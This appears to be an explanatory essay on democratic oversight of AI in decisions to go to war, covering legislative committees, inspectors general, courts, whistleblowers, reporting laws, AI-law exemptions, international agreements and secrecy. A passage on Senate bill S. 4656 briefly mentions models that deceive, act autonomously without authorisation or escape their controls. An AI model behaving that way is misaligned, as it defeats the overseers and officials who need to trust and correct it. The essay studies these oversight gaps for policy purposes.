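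Legislators may not read secret papers even when they have access to them. Before the vote on Iraq in October 2002, senators could consult a classified intelligence estimate of about 90 pages, which included dissents that the public version left out. According to later press reports, no more than six senators read beyond the summary. Those who had read the dissents could not describe them in the public debate.

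Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament. It can request secret papers on policy and on past operations of significant national interest, but ministers can withhold material and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports. Publication can be slow. The committee sent its report on Russia to the prime minister in October 2019, but it was not published until July 2020, after a general election. In 2004, the committee disclosed that it had not received eight relevant intelligence assessments during its inquiry into Iraq's weapons. An inventory of AI systems would help such a committee notice when relevant material was missing.

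The Australian government can go to war without a parliamentary vote. In 2023 it accepted a committee's advice to keep this power but to publish the objectives and legal basis of major operations. The law that created Parliament's intelligence committee bars it from reviewing the content or sources of assessments by the country's two main intelligence assessment agencies. This is a more serious limitation, because hidden AI would matter most in those assessments.

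### Inspectors and judges

Inspectors general work inside or alongside an agency and can see much more than most legislators. In the United States they can demand an agency's records, publish what classification allows and give the rest to congressional committees. The defence secretary may stop an inquiry to protect national security but must give Congress the reasons. Inspectors also depend for their jobs on the president, whose agencies they inspect. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

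In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on the Signal discussion of the attack in Yemen. The defence secretary had declined an interview and the app had deleted some messages, so investigators relied partly on the transcript that *The Atlantic* had published. If an official had instead asked a private chatbot whether to attack, no journalist would have had a copy of the conversation.

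Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can compel testimony and enter agency premises, so she can examine material that parliament's committee cannot. The public may receive only a shortened version of what she tells ministers. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, inspects the use of surveillance powers but has no general power to review assessments that lead to war.

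Courts rarely rule on whether a government may start a war. In December 2002 English judges refused to decide whether invading Iraq without a new UN resolution would be lawful, and American judges have repeatedly dismissed challenges to presidents' wars. Deeks expects little from the courts, though she thinks judges who authorise secret surveillance could ask how an AI tool had identified a suspect. Those judges would still depend on officials who may not understand the tool. Even with no AI involved, the office that coordinates American intelligence once misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance worked and misinformed the surveillance court. In a March 2026 lecture reported by Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks described oversight by Congress and the courts as reactive, a particular weakness when a war may begin within hours of a warning.

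### Whistleblowers who each know a part

A whistleblower has no power to demand documents and can report only what she already knows. In early 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, leaked an American request for help in spying on UN delegations before a possible vote on Iraq. Prosecutors dropped the case against her, although British secrecy law offers no public-interest defence. Andrew Wilkie, an Australian intelligence analyst, resigned shortly before the invasion and said publicly that the evidence did not justify it.

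Gun and Wilkie could recognise the problem from documents in front of them. In the threshold case, neither the integrator nor the analyst knows enough to raise the alarm. The integrator knows about the filter but not that the minister is relying on its results, and the analyst knows about the warning but not the hidden reports.

American intelligence staff and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it. The director of national intelligence then has seven days to send it to Congress. This process can take three weeks, which is too long to stop an imminent strike. The director may also fail to pass a complaint on. In 2019 the acting director at first withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Deeks hopes employees of AI companies will also report abuses. They may understand a model's faults better than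 anyone in government, but they often won't know which decisions the model has influenced.

### Reporting duties in late 2026

Several American laws require reports on the use of force, cyber operations or autonomous weapons. None of them clearly requires the president to disclose that AI contributed to a decision to start using force.

| Duty | Status in early October 2026 | What it would reveal |
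|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities | In force under the War Powers Resolution of 1973 | The circumstances, the legal authority and the expected scope of the operation; AI only if the president mentioned it |
| Presidential finding on a covert action | In force | The planned action, but not how analysts assessed the threat |
| Notice within 48 hours of certain sensitive military cyber operations | In force | Perhaps an automated operation, but not the software behind a human decision |
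| Annual report on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons, until 2029 | In force | Perhaps an automated self-defence system, but not a decision-support system |
| Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Pending in the annual defence bill | A false warning, if somebody recognised it as an AI fault |

The House passed its version of the defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. The incident programme would cover AI that the Pentagon develops, tests, buys or operates, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, partly because of a dispute over military action involving Iran. A Senate panel had by then approved its own provisions, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported.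 Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) explains that the Senate version also contains many reporting requirements and restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. In October campaigners were still asking for more, including Center for American Progress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

A separate Senate bill, S. 4656, covers "materially concerning model behavior". Its text on govinfo, the American government's publications site, gives deception and unauthorised autonomous action as examples. The bill would help Congress learn about a model that escaped its controls. But the filter in the threshold case worked exactly as configured, so the bill might never cover it.

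The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons may also change. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Emil Michael, the department's head of research, said that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. An earlier defence act requires the department to tell Congress about any change within 30 days. But the directive covers weapons, not intelligence assessments. The Federation of American Scientists recommended in May that governments require independent review and audit logs for military decision support, which would at least give inspectors records to examine.

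Neither Britain nor Australia appears to have a law that requires the government to tell parliament about AI in military or intelligence decisions.

### Exclusions from AI law

Civilian AI law fills few of these gaps. The EU's AI Act exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. If a company sells the same forecasting product to a city government and a defence ministry, it has to meet the Act's requirements for the sale to the city, but the Act does not cover the ministry's use of the product for defence.

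The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not cover national defence. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though these activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The same warning program could therefore have to meet those conditions if a civilian intelligence agency ran it, but fall outside the convention if a defence ministry did.

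The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) points out that civilian AI rules can affect the armed forces because the same technology has both civilian and military uses. It warns that these rules could raise costs for the armed forces or restrict the tools they can buy. The rules could also be useful, since a ministry might obtain documentation that a developer had to prepare for civilian customers.

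### What governments have agreed with one another

According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the American-led declaration of 2023 urges states to build auditable military AI and check that it complies with international law. The final text calls only for systems that a state's own defence personnel can audit, and gives other governments no right to inspect them.

The Seoul blueprint of September 2024 came closer to addressing decisions to go to war. Erskine and Miller note that it covers intelligence work and mentions the UN Charter. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, asking the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons. His report of June 2025 summarised the replies and listed existing and proposed norms. Erskine and Miller regard this as a significant change of direction, though still at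 an early stage. None of these documents requires governments to disclose that AI contributed to a decision to go to war.

There was less agreement in 2026. At the third summit on military AI, in A Coruña, Spain, in February, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not. The General Assembly had called for informal discussions of military AI in Geneva that year, and a separate group of government experts continued its work on autonomous weapons.

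In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, Deeks (2023) considered cooperation in small groups of states far more likely than treaties like those on nuclear arms. Allies share intelligence and may fight together, so each can ask how the other's software works and refuse to cooperate if the answer is poor. In Erskine's submission, Deeks suggests that the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) test how their AI systems interact as partners and as opponents. But an ally's doubts may have little effect. German intelligence, which controlled the informant Curveball, warned the CIA that he might be unreliable, and his claims still became part of the case for invading Iraq.

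### What a rival could safely know

Adversaries have exchanged some military information to prevent accidents. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea, and in 1988 they agreed to give each other notice of long-range missile launches. CNAS (2021) proposed similar confidence-building measures for AI, including standards for sharing information and giving notice about military systems.

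Whether to share a fact depends on what misunderstanding it could prevent and how the rival could exploit it. For the island state, the choices might look like this:

| Fact | Misunderstanding it could prevent | How the rival could exploit it | Share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where armed unmanned vehicles patrol and how to recognise them | A chance clash with the rival's vehicles | By avoiding the area, though it could probably find them anyway | Yes |
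| That jamming a vehicle's sonar may provoke warning shots | An exchange of fire like the one Deeks imagined | By testing how much jamming it can get away with | The general rule, without the exact settings |
| That a person must approve every strike | Fear that software will start a war | Hardly at all, but the rival cannot check the claim | Yes, though it may not be believed |
| The 0.7 threshold, the training data and the error rates | Very little | By hiding a real landing or staging a false one | No |
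| Records showing that an attack was a malfunction | Retaliation for a deliberate attack | By learning how the sensors work | The relevant parts, quickly |

Information also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway gave Russia advance notice of a scientific rocket launch, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and officials activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. If software monitors the radar, somebody also has to enter the notice into it.

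Defence ministries traditionally handled confidence-building measures, according to an article in Lawfare. A ministry that relies on commercial AI could promise to warn a rival before changing an automated defence system, then unknowingly break that promise when a vendor updates the model.

Deeks thinks that adversaries may forgive human errors more readily than errors by machines. A government that had sunk a foreign ship because of faulty software might therefore prefer to blame an officer. She recommends that governments commit to transparency about their reviews of AI errors, and suggests as a model the reviews that armed forces conduct after killing civilians. A government that made this commitment before an accident would find it harder to choose a convenient explanation afterwards.

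### The case for secrecy

A rival that learned how the sorting program worked could exploit it without hacking it. The rival could prepare a landing without the signs the program recognises best, or stage those signs to draw the island state's ships to the wrong place. The ministry might not realise that anyone was deceiving it. Published details cannot be made secret again, and an ally that found its intelligence in a parliamentary report might stop sharing it.

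Each additional reader also increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it within a year. In the most sensitive cases, an American president may tell only eight congressional leaders about a covert action, and the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 per cent. If all 535 members of Congress knew, it would be over 99 per cent. These constraints rule out many of the remedies that work for civilian AI. *The ethical problems of 'intelligence–AI'* (Bellaby, 2024) argues that intelligence agencies' use of AI undermines the proposed ways of making AI transparent.

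These are strong reasons to withhold thresholds and test results from the public and other states, but much weaker reasons to withhold them from an inspector with clearance. They also do not justify hiding that AI contributed to a warning, since American agencies have already advertised that they use AI for analysis.

Governments also use secrecy to hide mistakes. In 1953 the US Supreme Court allowed the government to withhold an air force accident report from the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash, because officials claimed that releasing it would endanger military secrets. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained no obvious secrets about the equipment on board.

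Patel thinks agencies can release more than they admit. Congress has required the government to consider declassifying important decisions of the secret surveillance court, and the public has learned a good deal about long-hidden programs from the published versions. She wanted similar summaries of the AI inventories that the October 2024 memorandum required. Since that memorandum is no longer in force, Congress would probably have to create the duty itself. It could let agencies delay release, for example until they had retired the system.

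### Reasons that software cannot supply

Suppose the island state published the sorting program, its threshold and all hundred reports. Citizens could find the fault in the warning but would still not know why the government thought the island was worth going to war over. Bianca Baggiarini, a researcher at Deakin University in Australia, argues in Erskine's submission that governments should not put technical transparency ahead of social and political transparency. In *Algorithmic war and the dangers of in-visibility, anonymity, and fragmentation* (Baggiarini, 2024), she goes further and calls the wish for more transparent algorithms misguided. She argues that algorithmic decision-making naturally conceals, partly because it makes the people involved anonymous and fragments what they do. She expects AI-enabled decisions on war to undermine democratic legitimacy.

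Leaders can even use technical disclosure to avoid political questions. A minister asked why diplomacy had failed might reply that the program was right in 94 per cent of its tests, which could be accurate but would not explain the failure.

Public arguments for war usually depend on claims of fact, so "misguided" is too strong. In 2002 the British government gave its reasons for confronting Iraq in plain language, and members of parliament could debate them freely, but they did not know how thin the evidence was for the claim that Iraq could have weapons ready within 45 minutes. Members debating a landing that is "likely within weeks" would need to know that the estimate came from software, and whether anyone had checked what the software left out. They could then ask the prime minister whether she would still go to war without the estimate.
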